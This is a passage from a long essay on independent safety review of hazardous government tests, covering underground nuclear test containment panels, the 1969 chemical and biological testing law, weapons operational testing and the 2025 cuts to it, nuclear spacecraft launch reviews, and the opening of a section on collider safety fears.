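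That year the White House Office of Science and Technology asked a committee of scientists to review the safety of underground testing. The chairman, Kenneth Pitzer, was a chemist and university president who had been the AEC's director of research. His committee considered whether large tests could cause damaging earthquakes, contaminate groundwater or leak radioactive gas. In November 1968 it reported that earthquakes were a serious concern. It advised the AEC to make a convincing case that it needed large tests, and to let the public discuss the risks as far as secrecy allowed.

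The AEC thought a damaging earthquake very unlikely, and in December it went ahead with Benham, a Nevada test of just over a megaton. The committee's report did not become public until 1969. The AEC had not chosen these reviewers, which was an improvement on the fallout reviews of the 1950s, but the committee could not delay a test or control when its advice was published.

### Cannikin and the missing dissent

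The AEC held its largest underground tests on Amchitka, an island off Alaska. In October 1969 it fired a test of about one megaton there to find out whether the island could contain a bigger one. The bigger test, Cannikin, was of a missile-defence warhead with a yield of just under 5 megatons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), it was too large to carry out safely in Nevada.

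The new National Environmental Policy Act required the AEC to publish a statement of the test's environmental risks. In 1971 conservation organisations sued, arguing that the statement left out responsible scientific opinion against the test. The federal appeal court in Washington held that the statement had to acknowledge such opposing views. The government tried to keep its internal papers secret, but the lawsuit led to the release of some, including a memorandum in which Russell Train, chairman of the President's Council on Environmental Quality, warned that the test might cause an earthquake and a tsunami.

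On 6 November 1971 the Supreme Court voted four to three against stopping the test, and the AEC fired Cannikin a few hours later. No destructive earthquake or tsunami followed. As with Trinity, the safe outcome does little to show whether the review was sound. The AEC may well have been right about the geology, but its published statement had made expert opinion look more united than it was. The officials who disagreed knew the evidence but could not stop the test, and the judges who could have stopped it were poorly placed to assess either the seismology or the secret military case for going ahead.

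### Baneberry

By then a containment failure in Nevada had already changed how the AEC reviewed its tests. Underground explosions usually stay underground because the surrounding rock seals them in. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of OTA's 1989 report, compares the process to a stone arch. The explosion vaporises rock and makes a cavity full of hot, high-pressure gas, mostly steam. The cavity pushes the rock around it outwards, and when the rock springs back it locks into a shell under compression. If the compressive stress is greater than the gas pressure, it closes cracks and keeps new ones from opening. Crews also seal the hole above the device with gravel, sand and solid plugs.

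Burying the device deeper gives more protection. By the 1980s the approximate rule was:

depth in feet = 400 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3), with a minimum of 600 feet

The yield in this formula is the largest the device could credibly produce, which could be well above the expected yield. A 20-kiloton maximum requires a depth of about 1,090 feet, and a 150-kiloton maximum about 2,130 feet. The testers learned such rules partly from failures. The original formula used 300 instead of 400. Blanca, in 1958, was the first test buried at exactly the depth this gave. It vented, and planners then added a few hundred feet.

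About three and a half minutes after the Baneberry test on 18 December 1970, gas broke through to the surface and kept coming out for hours. It carried about 6.7 million curies, measured as of 12 hours after the test, and monitors tracked the material as far as the Canadian border. Later analysis discredited the first explanation, that the explosion had turned undetected groundwater to steam. The more likely explanation is that water-soaked clay was too weak to hold together the compressed shell around the explosion, a buried face of hard rock reflected the shock back, and a nearby fault gave the gas a way out. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* still described the exact cause as a mystery in 1989.

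There had been warning signs. In the Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995), a book of interviews with people who worked on containment, Billy Hudson of the Livermore weapons laboratory recalled that crews had a lot of trouble drilling the hole. He and some colleagues had questions they would have liked answered first, although he didn't think any of them had reason to expect a venting. Another Livermore scientist said in the same book that calculations after the accident treated the rock as the same in every direction and wrongly showed a sound protective shell. Years later he added the clay, the hard rock and the differences across the fault to a two-dimensional calculation, and on the first run the shell failed to form. So the standard calculation might only have reassured a panel that asked for it in 1970.

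The AEC stopped testing while it investigated. OTA says the halt lasted seven months, but the Defense Nuclear Agency book dates the first new test to 16 June 1971, just under six months after the accident. The AEC moved people and facilities away from the firing areas and replaced its Test Evaluation Panel with a stricter one, the CEP, which had more experts on rock and water. Scolman, a former test director, recalled in the same book that the old panel had never been much of an obstacle, but that he "worried mightily" about getting a test through the CEP.

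### How the new panel worked

The Containment Evaluation Panel (CEP) first met in March 1971. It had a chairman and up to 11 members. Six came from the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, the Defense Nuclear Agency (the Pentagon body that studied the effects of nuclear weapons), the US Geological Survey and the Desert Research Institute. Another three to five were chosen for their expertise. Each institution nominated its member, the chairman had to agree, and the Manager of Nevada Operations approved the appointment. The manager also appointed the chairman and was responsible for carrying out the tests.

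A design went through the panel in five steps:

1. The laboratory that wanted the test proposed a site, and the Geological Survey described the rock there. After drilling, the laboratory measured the hole and designed the plugs.
2. The laboratory presented its design to the panel, whose charter told members to disregard cost, schedule and the purpose of the test.
3. Each member gave a judgment and a grade. A meant high confidence that the explosion would stay contained, B meant less but still adequate confidence, and C meant some doubt. A member could also declare the design impossible to categorise. The panel did not vote.
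4. The chairman summarised these judgments in a recommendation to the manager.
5. The manager decided whether to request permission to fire. Every member's statement and grade went with the request.

The last step made disagreement hard to hide, because a panel member who doubted a design put his objection on file under his own name, where the officials approving the test would see it. In 1953, by contrast, the AEC had turned a divided meeting about the Utah sheep into a single joint statement.

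The panel's approval did not settle when a test would take place. The Test Controller, the official in charge on the day, had his own advisers on radiation, weather and medicine. The day before the test, the laboratory had to report whether the crew had filled the hole according to plan. Weather delayed about a third of tests, one of them by 16 days.

The panel's main weakness was how its members were appointed. Most of the institutions with a seat also had some part in the testing. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes the six institutional members as representatives, but James Carothers, who chaired the panel from 1971 and conducted the interviews for the Defense Nuclear Agency book, insisted that they served as individuals. He acknowledged that critics suspected the panel was a rubber stamp. He was not a neutral witness, since he had run Livermore's test programme before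 he became chairman.

Still, these members' stake in continued testing gave them a reason to reject a doubtful design, at least where a leak would be large enough for outsiders to detect. The laboratories had lost about half a year of testing after Baneberry, and might have lost more after another accident like it. AEC officials in the 1950s could hope that a high dose in Utah would go unnoticed, but a cloud from a leak like Baneberry's would be visible within minutes.

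The panel had experts who understood the designs, but it relied on the laboratories for many of the facts. It accepted the laboratory's figure for the maximum credible yield, which determined the depth of burial, and assumed that crews would build what the drawings showed. Carothers defended this reliance as trust in honest colleagues. Members could find a flaw in an argument about geology, but an error in the laboratory's yield figure would carry over into the panel's own conclusions.

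The panel could be demanding when the facts were in doubt. Before a test called Galena, instrument readings indicated a possible gap of about 30 feet in the material filling the hole. The laboratory was sure there was no gap but could not prove it, so the panel met on a Saturday and assumed there was. Members concluded that the explosion would still stay contained, and it did.

### What a C meant

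*Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* reports that the manager never submitted a request to fire if any member had given the design a C. So although the panel had no formal veto, in practice one doubtful member could hold up a test.

It is weaker evidence that members never had doubts. Carothers said he would not send a design forward with a C, but would suggest that the laboratory might like to provide more information first. Jack House of Los Alamos recalled that Bill Twenhofel, a member from the Geological Survey, gave a C to a test called Rousanne because the laboratory had used an unfamiliar method to describe the site. House's team went to Denver and explained the method to him. Twenhofel changed his statement, and the test went ahead.

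The process may have worked as it should, because an explanation should remove a doubt that rests on a misunderstanding. Nothing in House's account suggests that anyone put pressure on Twenhofel. But the procedure removed every C before the manager made his request, so a count of requests with a C was bound to be zero. A better measure would be how often a member first gave a C, and whether the laboratory then changed the design or only persuaded the member. The grades also did not cover every case. In 1984 Mundo, a joint American and British test, went forward although it was rated "unable to categorize".

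### Four failures

The panel counted any unplanned release of radioactive material from a test to the atmosphere as a containment failure. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* lists four such failures in more than 200 tests since 1970.

| Test | Grades beforehand | Release in curies | Where monitors detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camphor, June 1971 | Six of the top grade | 360 | On the test site only |
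| Diagonal Line, November 1971 | All A except one B | 6,800 | Beyond the site |
| Riola, September 1980 | Eight A | 3,100 | Beyond the site |
| Agrini, March 1984 | Seven A, two B | 690 | On the test site only |

The four releases totaled less than 1/500 of Baneberry's. But panel members had expressed high confidence in designs that leaked, and each failure had a different cause.

Camphor was only the fourth test after the halt. Jerry Kennedy, who directed it, said that his team had used less filling material than on its previous tunnel test because so many others had gone well. Hot gas eroded successive seals, and only the last steel door held, leaking slightly. The panel rejected the original location for Riola, then approved a new site after the laboratory moved the test. The device exploded with a small fraction of its expected yield, and a plug failed. The two Bs for Agrini reflected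 a new way of filling the hole, but the leak came up through the column of broken rock above the explosion.

An A did not always mean that a member expected nothing to leak, and Diagonal Line is the clearest example. The panel thought it highly probable that gas would seep out hours or days after the test, because the rock contained carbonates that give off carbon dioxide when heated. Members still gave the test almost entirely As because they did not expect anyone to detect the gas beyond the site. The officials who approved the test decided that its purpose outweighed the risk. Instruments beyond the site did detect the gas, and nobody tested in that area again.

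### What two per cent can and cannot prove

Four failures in 200 tests is a rate of 2%, but an estimate based on so few failures is imprecise. If every test had the same probability of failing, the 95% confidence interval for that probability would be roughly 0.5% to 5%. There were somewhat more than 200 tests, so the actual figures are slightly lower.

This is an estimate of how often approved tests leaked. Measuring the panel's contribution would also require knowing how many designs would have leaked without it, and several very different panels would fit the same record. If 2% of the designs brought to the panel would have leaked and it approved everything, 2% of the approved tests would leak. If 10% would have leaked and the panel caught four-fifths of them, then out of 1,000 designs it would reject 80 bad ones and approve 920, of which 20, or about 2.2%, would leak. Four failures are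 too few to distinguish these two rates, so the record can't be used to tell whether the panel was useless or excellent.

Nobody fired the designs that the panel turned down, so there is no evidence of whether they would have leaked. Riola's first site, for example, might have been safe. There was also no comparison group, because every test after Baneberry went through the panel.

Underground tests released about 25.3 million curies up to the end of 1970 and about 54,000 from then until 1988, but this drop doesn't show how much the panel contributed, because the engineering changed at the same time. Crews sealed the cables that had often carried gas to the surface, and planners avoided wet clay and carbonate rock. Carothers himself gave much of the credit to the people who installed the seals. The panel probably encouraged these improvements. Hudson, who became an alternate member, thought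 designers were more careful because they knew they would have to answer a group of bright people. If he was right, the panel's most useful effect was on designs it never had to reject, and this would not appear in any count of its decisions.

It is also hard to say whether a B was a useful warning. Members gave at least one B to two of the four tests that later failed. This would suggest that those members had noticed something if Bs were rare, but not if half of all tests received one. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* gives the grades for the failures and only a few other tests, too few to show how common Bs were.

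A good safety record can also weaken the review that helped produce it. Robert Brownlee of Los Alamos complained to Carothers that, because his laboratory had not had a leak since Baneberry, people there kept asking why it needed containment specialists. Livermore's failures helped him answer them.

### A success that killed someone

The panel gave nine A ratings to Midas Myth, a test on 15 February 1984 in a tunnel under Rainier Mesa. All the radioactive material stayed contained, so the test was a success by the panel's definition. Three hours after the explosion, the cavity collapsed and the ground above it fell in. The collapse damaged equipment trailers and injured several people, one of whom later died of complications.

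The members overlooked the risk of a collapse partly because they were judging a different danger, radioactive leaks. But the people running the test overlooked it too. Nobody did the analysis, because no tunnel test had ever left a crater at the surface. Explosions of the same yield at the same depth, fired in vertical holes in another part of the test site, had sometimes left craters. A committee that studied the accident concluded that there had been an appreciable chance of one at Midas Myth too.

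The specialists had sorted their experience by type of test. If they had sorted it by yield and depth, the available data would have shown them the danger. Nine independent grades gave much less assurance than they seemed to if all nine members thought of tunnel tests in the same way. Perhaps only someone who did not know the categories would have asked why people were allowed to stand on top of the mesa.

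### Releases that did not count

The panel defined success as no radioactivity off the site that normal monitoring equipment could detect, and no unanticipated release on the site. The later version of the charter, printed in the Defense Nuclear Agency book, limited the on-site condition to the first 24 hours. Deliberate releases did not count as failures.

The most important deliberate release followed the Mighty Oak test on 10 April 1986. In tests of this kind, radiation from the explosion travelled down a long pipe to military equipment, and heavy doors then had to shut before the debris arrived. Three sealed compartments, one inside another, gave further protection. At Mighty Oak the doors failed, and the test destroyed equipment worth $32 million. Radioactive material broke out of the first two compartments, but the third held. The operators then released 36,000 curies from the tunnel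 over about four weeks to get back in.

The Mighty Oak release was more than three times the total from all four official containment failures, and two-thirds of everything that underground tests released between Baneberry and the end of 1988. There is a good argument for treating it separately, because the operators could filter the gas, dilute it and wait for winds blowing towards sparsely populated country, which is far safer than a sudden venting. But they had to release so much because most of the containment system had failed, so saying only that Mighty Oak was not a containment failure would mislead people about how well the design had worked.

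Misty Rain had been a near miss a year earlier, in April 1985. It had only two of the usual three compartments, but the panel still gave it eight As and one B. One set of doors stopped a couple of inches short of closing, and another closed only a fifth of the way. Byron Ristvet, who helped inspect the damage, told Carothers that he then predicted the failure at Mighty Oak about six months in advance. He said he advised going ahead anyway because fixing the design would cost more than the equipment was worth. Ristvet was recalling this years later, and other specialists never agreed on what caused the failure. If his account is accurate, he had a specific and correct worry but weighed it mainly as a risk to equipment.

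The number of releases depends heavily on how a release is defined. The panel had four failures, but OTA found that 126 tests since 1970 had let some radioactive material into the air. In 108 of them, the material came from routine work such as drilling for samples, and these releases averaged about 50 curies. A resident could reasonably want to know the total even if most of the releases seemed trivial.

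### OTA's verdict

Congress asked OTA, its own technical advisory office, to examine the tests after press reports that repeated explosions had weakened Rainier Mesa. OTA found that the mesa was no more likely to leak than the ordinary test areas. Rock samples showed lasting damage only close to each explosion, and the tests in the mesa's tunnels were deeper and farther apart than those in the ordinary areas. OTA concluded that the testers had made the chance of an accidental release "as remote as possible" and had adopted essentially every suggestion for improving safety. Someone who had stood at the worst point on the site boundary for every test since Baneberry would have received as much extra radiation as a person normally gets from background sources in 32 minutes.

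OTA did not run tests or work for the department that did, so its verdict deserves more weight than the testers' own. But it got much of its information from the testers, and its finding that nobody had any further suggestions depends on who was asked. Of the 14 people listed for its workshop on containment, 12, including Carothers, came from the weapons laboratories, government agencies or contractors involved in testing.

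The 32-minute figure also covers only past releases, so it is a poor guide to the risk of a rare disaster. OTA estimated that the worst plausible venting of the largest permitted test would release about 150 million curies, more than 20 times as much as Baneberry. No test had vented since 1970, but zero ventings in 200 tests is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a risk of up to about 1.5% per test. At a dozen tests a year, a 1.5% risk would mean a one-in-six chance each year of at least one venting. The record was too short to show that the true risk was much lower, though the physics and the layers of seals suggest that it probably was.

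### Why people still distrusted the tests

OTA believed the tests were safe. It attributed public distrust partly to the atmospheric tests and to recent problems at nuclear weapons plants, which had damaged confidence in the Energy Department, the AEC's successor. But it also blamed the department's secrecy about the current programme. The department announced a test in advance only if people in Las Vegas might feel the ground move. It announced that gas had seeped out later only if it expected somebody to detect the gas off the site. Many tests that released small amounts therefore remained secret.

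The policy depended on the department's predictions, which were sometimes wrong. When Riola leaked in 1980, officials did not expect the gas to be detectable beyond the boundary, so they did not tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was responsible for monitoring there. The EPA learned of the leak 12½ hours later. Something similar happened in 1986, when drilling after a test called Glencoe released gas. Both releases were tiny, but residents who heard about them afterwards learned that the department could know of a leak and say nothing. Dose estimates could not resolve that complaint.

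OTA recommended announcing every test, or at least every test that released radioactive material. It considered the secrecy hard to justify because outsiders usually found out about the tests anyway. By keeping quiet about releases that OTA considered harmless, the department made them look like something to hide.

OTA's model for improvement was a network of 18 community monitoring stations around the test site, begun in 1981 and based on a similar network near the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. Local people, science teachers where possible, ran the stations. The instruments could detect the small rise in natural radiation that comes with low air pressure. Each station posted its readings publicly and sent them to local newspapers. In July 1988 the station manager at Alamo, Nevada, reported an average of 13 microroentgens an hour, within the normal range for the United States.

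The stations depended on the Energy Department for funding and equipment, and the EPA serviced the instruments and analysed the samples. The Desert Research Institute, which managed the network and checked its quality, also had a seat on the containment panel. Residents gained access to measurements that did not have to pass through the department's press office, but they could not use these measurements to check the panel's reasoning about the next test or to detect a leak that stayed within the site.

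Citizen Alert, a Nevada campaign group, ran its own tests on water from 14 places around the site and found no detectable tritium or fission products. The study was small and covered only one possible route of contamination, but its result agreed with the government's, and the group had no reason to favor the Energy Department.

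## Reviewers made separate by law since 1969

The agency that ran the Nevada tests created its own containment panel and could have changed the panel's rules or dissolved it. Congress or the President has ordered outside review of some other hazardous activities, whether or not the agency in charge wants it. Such an order makes the review hard to avoid, but does less to protect the reviewers' staffing, access to information and influence.

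### The Dugway sheep

On 13 March 1968, a jet sprayed the nerve agent VX over Dugway Proving Ground, the US Army's chemical and biological test site in Utah. The next day, sheep began dying in Skull Valley, about 30 miles away. About 6,400 died within a week, and another 600 that could no longer move or eat had to be slaughtered, according to Axios' *Flashback* (2024).

Dugway officials told reporters that they had tested no chemical weapons in the relevant period. They maintained this for a week, until Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document confirming the spraying, as *That Time the Military Accidentally Killed Thousands of Sheep* (2026) recounts. Brigadier General William Stone then led a formal investigation for the army, and the army acknowledged probable traces of nerve agent in samples from the valley. In April the Defense Department conceded that the evidence pointed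 to the army's involvement, but said too many questions remained to assign blame.

The army kept to this position for decades. A later commander of Dugway said that the army had never accepted responsibility, because scientists had not identified the precise chain of causes. Nobody knew exactly how the VX had travelled, but that was a poor reason to doubt that it had reached the sheep. Scientists from outside the army took part in the investigation, and the agent in the sheep matched a sample that Dugway supplied. The owners of the sheep that died in Utah in 1953 had no such match to show a court.

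### What the 1969 law requires

The deaths caused an uproar, and on 19 November 1969 Congress restricted open-air tests of lethal chemical agents and of any biological warfare agent. Under the procedure in the U.S. Code (2021), nobody may spend federal money on such a test until it has passed these steps:

1. The Secretary of Defense determines that the test is necessary for national security.
2. The Secretary of Defense gives the details to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who may direct the Surgeon General and other qualified people to review the hazards to public health and recommend precautions.
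3. The Secretary of Defense carries out the recommended precautions. If they would prevent the test, the President may decide that national security overrides them, but must explain the decision to Congress.
4. The Secretary of Defense notifies Congress at least 30 days before the test, unless the President has overridden the reviewers.

At Bikini, Stafford Warren had to persuade the admiral he worked for. Under the 1969 law, the health reviewers work outside the defence department, and the defence secretary cannot simply ignore their recommendations. If a recommendation would stop the test, only the President can overrule it.

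Other parts of the law are weaker. The health secretary is allowed, but not required, to order a review. The reviewers depend on the Defense Department for the details of the test. The President can suspend the whole procedure during a war declared by Congress or during a national emergency, which presidents can declare themselves.

The reviewers have had little chance to use their power, so it is hard to know whether a health official would oppose the Pentagon over a test. President Nixon renounced biological weapons six days after the law took effect, and the army stopped open-air testing of lethal nerve agents at about the same time. The law probably helped to end these tests by making them more trouble to hold.

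### Testing a weapon as soldiers would use it

Most weapons tests put the weapon's users at risk more than people living nearby, and the main worry is that a weapon will pass its tests and fail in combat. A developer's test checks whether the weapon meets its technical specification. Engineers usually run it with well-maintained equipment and change one condition at a time to find the cause of a fault. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable when typical military users operate it. A radio might reach its specified range on a test site and still be useless to a tired soldier setting it up in the dark while an enemy jams the signal.

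Both kinds of test are necessary, but the armed services had a stake in the results of both. In 1970 the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, a group of outsiders led by the insurance executive Gilbert Fitzhugh, reported on how the Pentagon was run. It found that operational test results often came too late to affect the decision to produce a weapon, and that nobody above the individual services oversaw such testing. It recommended a separate test agency for the whole department. The services responded by setting up test organisations separate from their own developers. But the Pentagon official who oversaw testing still worked under the head of research and engineering, who was responsible for developing weapons.

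In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, after a 91–5 vote in the Senate. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) traces the vote to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The President appoints the director, a civilian, with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code, the director is independent of the officials who buy and develop weapons, and can report to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The director also reports to Congress every year, so a defence secretary cannot easily hide an unwelcome finding from the legislators who approve funding.

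The services still run the operational tests. But for a major programme, the services may not begin testing until the director has approved the test plan, and they may not move to full production until the director has reported on the results. The director can therefore block an inadequate test but can only advise on the weapon itself, so the Secretary of Defense may buy a weapon that the director has reported to be ineffective, provided that Congress has been told.

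### The Bradley dispute

The 1983 law did not settle how realistic a test had to be. The army and an air force colonel, James Burton, argued over this in the mid-1980s. The best-known account is Burton's own book, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), which is written from his side of the dispute.

The Bradley fighting vehicle, which carries infantry into battle, had aluminium armour and held fuel, cannon ammunition and anti-tank missiles close to the soldiers inside. Burton worked on testing in the office of the Secretary of Defense and had helped to start a programme in 1984 for firing live weapons at American vehicles and aircraft. He wanted the army to load Bradleys as it would for combat and hit them with Soviet anti-tank weapons, at points chosen to match where hits occur in war.

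The army's Ballistic Research Laboratory preferred to build up knowledge from smaller, controlled tests. According to Burton, the early shots left out most of what could kill the crew. By his account, the testers put water in the fuel tanks and inert ammunition in the racks, and used Romanian rockets with smaller warheads than the Soviet ones. If he was right, the tests spared the equipment but sacrificed realism, as the Mark 14 torpedo's exercise heads had, and could not show whether a vehicle carrying real fuel and ammunition would burn or explode when hit.

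The army had a serious defence. It had never designed the Bradley to stop large anti-tank weapons, so it already knew they would go through the armour, and destroying expensive vehicles to confirm this seemed wasteful. Controlled shots also supplied data for computer models that could estimate the effects of many untested shots. A few random shots give a poor estimate of the average result. If five of ten destroyed the vehicle, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of destruction would run from about 19% to 81%.

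Everyone agreed that the armour could be pierced, but Burton wanted to know how many people would die afterwards and whether moving the fuel and ammunition would save some of them. A model could answer that only if it already described fires, explosions and flying fragments correctly, and the early tests had excluded those effects. Even a few shots at loaded vehicles could expose a danger missing from the model.

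Burton's objections reached Congress, which held hearings and pressed for tests on loaded vehicles. The later firings confirmed that ammunition and fuel inside the vehicle, and fragments thrown off the inner face of the armour, seriously endangered the crew. Testers also compared the standard Bradley with a version that stored more of its fuel and ammunition away from the soldiers. The army added armour, fitted liners to catch fragments and moved some of the ammunition, but it did not adopt every change Burton wanted.

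Burton left before it ended. His office was outside the army, but that did not protect his career. The air force, which controlled his postings, ordered him to a job in Ohio, and he retired in 1986 instead. That year Congress required realistic live-fire tests of major systems before full production, on vehicles equipped for combat, with particular attention to casualties. The Secretary of Defense can waive a full test by certifying to Congress that it would be too expensive and impractical. Since 1994 the operational test director has overseen these tests too.

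### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the test office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also ended the office's contractor support within seven days and put its senior civilian leaders on leave. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found the office doing redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

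Published counts of the office's earlier staff differ. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Warren's letter cites the same audit but gives a starting figure of 126. On either count, the office lost most of its civilian posts and later regained some.

The number of programmes it oversaw fell too, from 265 in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. The cuts did not cause every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged with others. Even so, by GAO's figures, the number of programmes for each civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the order to 3.8 in January 2026, and the office had also lost contractors. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. They lost access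 for about two months to test data that a contractor managed, and had less space that was secure enough for classified work.

The argument for the cuts is that delay also kills people, because a soldier who waits three years for a better weapon fights with a worse one in the meantime. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying he meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". It also reports that GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. But such faults can take years to appear, and an office with fewer experts will find fewer of them.

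Congress would need to know how much delay the office had caused and which of its work was redundant before it could judge whether the exchange was worth it. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained in August 2026 that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. The department had also missed a deadline for telling Congress how the cuts had affected testing. The expected saving is about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the department proposed to spend in 2027, so avoiding one faulty purchase could save more than the cuts.

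Some critics suspected retaliation. An October 2025 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office cited press reports that Hegseth was punishing the testing office for adding Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, to its oversight list. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a general drive to cut staff, and the letter contains no direct evidence of motive.

The office then became harder for the public to follow. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) describes how its director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports on 30 July 2026. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is real in principle, but copies of the old reports were already widely available. POGO, a group that campaigns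 against government waste, found that the reports were still on the department's website on 17 August, with only the links removed, and republished them. The restriction will probably do more to keep future reports from voters than to keep the old ones from foreign governments.

Congress has resisted the order but has not reversed it. A law passed in late 2025 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and Warren and Norcross argue that the department is not complying. In late November 2026 the two armed services committees were still negotiating the next annual defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The House version has a section on the office's deputy directors, who lost their senior rank under the 2025 order. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless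 and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate committee, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes. As chair, he could hold hearings and press for more money, but Hegseth's department would still do the hiring.

### Nuclear material on spacecraft

Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, usually because they travel too far from the Sun to rely on solar panels. An accident could scatter it. In 1964 an American navigation satellite failed to reach orbit, and its plutonium burned up high in the atmosphere. After that, designers built power sources to stay intact instead of burning up.

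From the 1960s, a temporary panel of experts from several agencies reviewed each such launch, according to Helton, Garman and colleagues, who work for NASA and three other federal bodies. The panel did not start from nothing. The Energy Department, which supplied the power source, usually wrote a safety analysis, and the panel looked for mistakes in it. Such an analysis lists the accidents that could happen, from an explosion on the launch pad to a fall from orbit, and for each one estimates:

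chance of a harmful dose = P(accident) × P(release | accident) × P(harmful dose | release)

The analysts then add up the results. With invented numbers, a 1-in-50 chance of an accident, a 1-in-1,000 chance that it releases plutonium and a 1-in-100 chance that the release gives somebody a harmful dose multiply to give an overall chance of 1 in 5 million. If a reviewer shows that the container is ten times more likely to break than the analysts assumed, the overall chance rises to 1 in 500,000. A reviewer can also find an accident that the analysts left off the list, an error that better estimates of the other numbers would not correct.

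In August 2019 President Trump replaced the temporary panels with a standing Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. *Trump Issues New Launch Guidelines for Nuclear Spacecraft* reported that NASA had to set up the board, with members from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and NASA. The board evaluates the quality of the safety analysis and identifies significant gaps.

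The White House memorandum sorts government launches into three tiers. Tier I launches carry the smallest risks, and the head of the sponsoring agency can approve them without the board's review. Tier II covers missions with larger amounts of radioactive material, missions using reactors with low-enriched uranium, and any mission with at least a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that gives a member of the public 5 to 25 rem. That is roughly the dose from 5 to 25 abdominal CT scans, according to CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New Memorandum Mean for Nuclear-Powered Space Missions?*. The board reviews Tier II missions, but the agency head still decides. Tier III launches carry the largest risks and need White House approval.

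A standing board can remember what went wrong in the last analysis, and agencies know in advance what it will expect. But the White House, which approved major nuclear launches under the old rules, no longer makes the final decision on Tier II launches. The head of the agency that wants to launch now makes it, and must consider the board's findings but can reject them.

The tiers also give the first safety analysis a good deal of influence over who checks it. In the invented example, an estimate of 1 in 5 million could keep a small mission in Tier I, where the board would never see the mistake about the container. The fixed limits on amounts of material and the rules for reactors prevent this for larger missions, where it would matter most. Ground Based Space Matters' *Presidential Memorandum Addresses FAA Regulation of Commercial Space Nuclear Power Sources* (2019) explains that the Secretary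 of Transportation, who licenses commercial launches, can ask the board to review them.

### How easily a government can undo them

| | If the reviewers object | Who supplies their money and staff | How the arrangement could be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health review of open-air tests | The President can overrule them | The health department, outside the Pentagon | Congress repeals the law, or the President suspends it in an emergency |
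| Operational test director | An inadequate test plan cannot go ahead, but a poor weapon can | The Defense Department, with money voted by Congress | Congress repeals the law, or the defence secretary cuts the staff |
| Nuclear launch board | The agency head or the White House decides | The member agencies, including NASA | A President issues a new memorandum |

Only the test office lost most of its staff, even though it has a basis in statute, a Senate-confirmed director and the right to report directly to Congress. The launch board is legally the easiest to abolish, since a President created it and another could replace it without asking Congress. But the test office examines many expensive programmes every year and regularly publishes bad news about them, so people in power have more reason to want it smaller. The launch board deals with only occasional missions, and the health reviewers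 have had almost no tests to stop.

Because of the statute, Hegseth could not close the office or put its director under the officials who buy weapons. Congress's auditors could also find out what the cuts had done, because the office answers to Congress. But Congress had specified the director's duties and not how many staff were needed to perform them, and the AI audit laws that states have begun to pass could leave the same gap. A minimum staff or a guaranteed share of each weapon's budget would have been harder to cut by memorandum, though it would also protect redundant work. Congress could limit that problem by letting the defence secretary propose cuts and requiring congressional approval before anyone leaves.

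## Collider safety reviews and experiments on paid reviewers, 1999–2013

A particle collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York state was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was working on a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some people feared that one of these machines might destroy the Earth. As with the fear that the Trinity test would ignite the air, nobody could test for the danger without risking it. The public had to rely on arguments, and almost everyone who could assess them was a physicist.

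### Strange matter and small black holes

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. Theorists have speculated that matter that also contains strange quarks might be more stable, and they call a small lump of it a strangelet. A negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei, absorb them and keep growing until it converted the whole planet. A positively charged one would be harmless. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for a disaster: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough, the stable form is negatively charged, and colliding nuclei can produce it. They thought each condition unlikely, particularly the last two.

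The other main fear was a microscopic black hole that would swallow the matter around it. Jaffe and colleagues dismissed this risk for RHIC because they estimated that gravity between the colliding particles would be about 10^22 times too weak to matter. In 2001, however, theorists suggested that gravity might be much stronger at very short distances if space had extra dimensions. In that case, the LHC might make a black hole every second.

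### Collisions in nature

The main reply to both fears is that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars. A cosmic-ray proton that strikes a stationary proton matches a head-on collision in a collider if

energy of the cosmic ray = (energy of the collision)² / (2 × rest energy of a proton)

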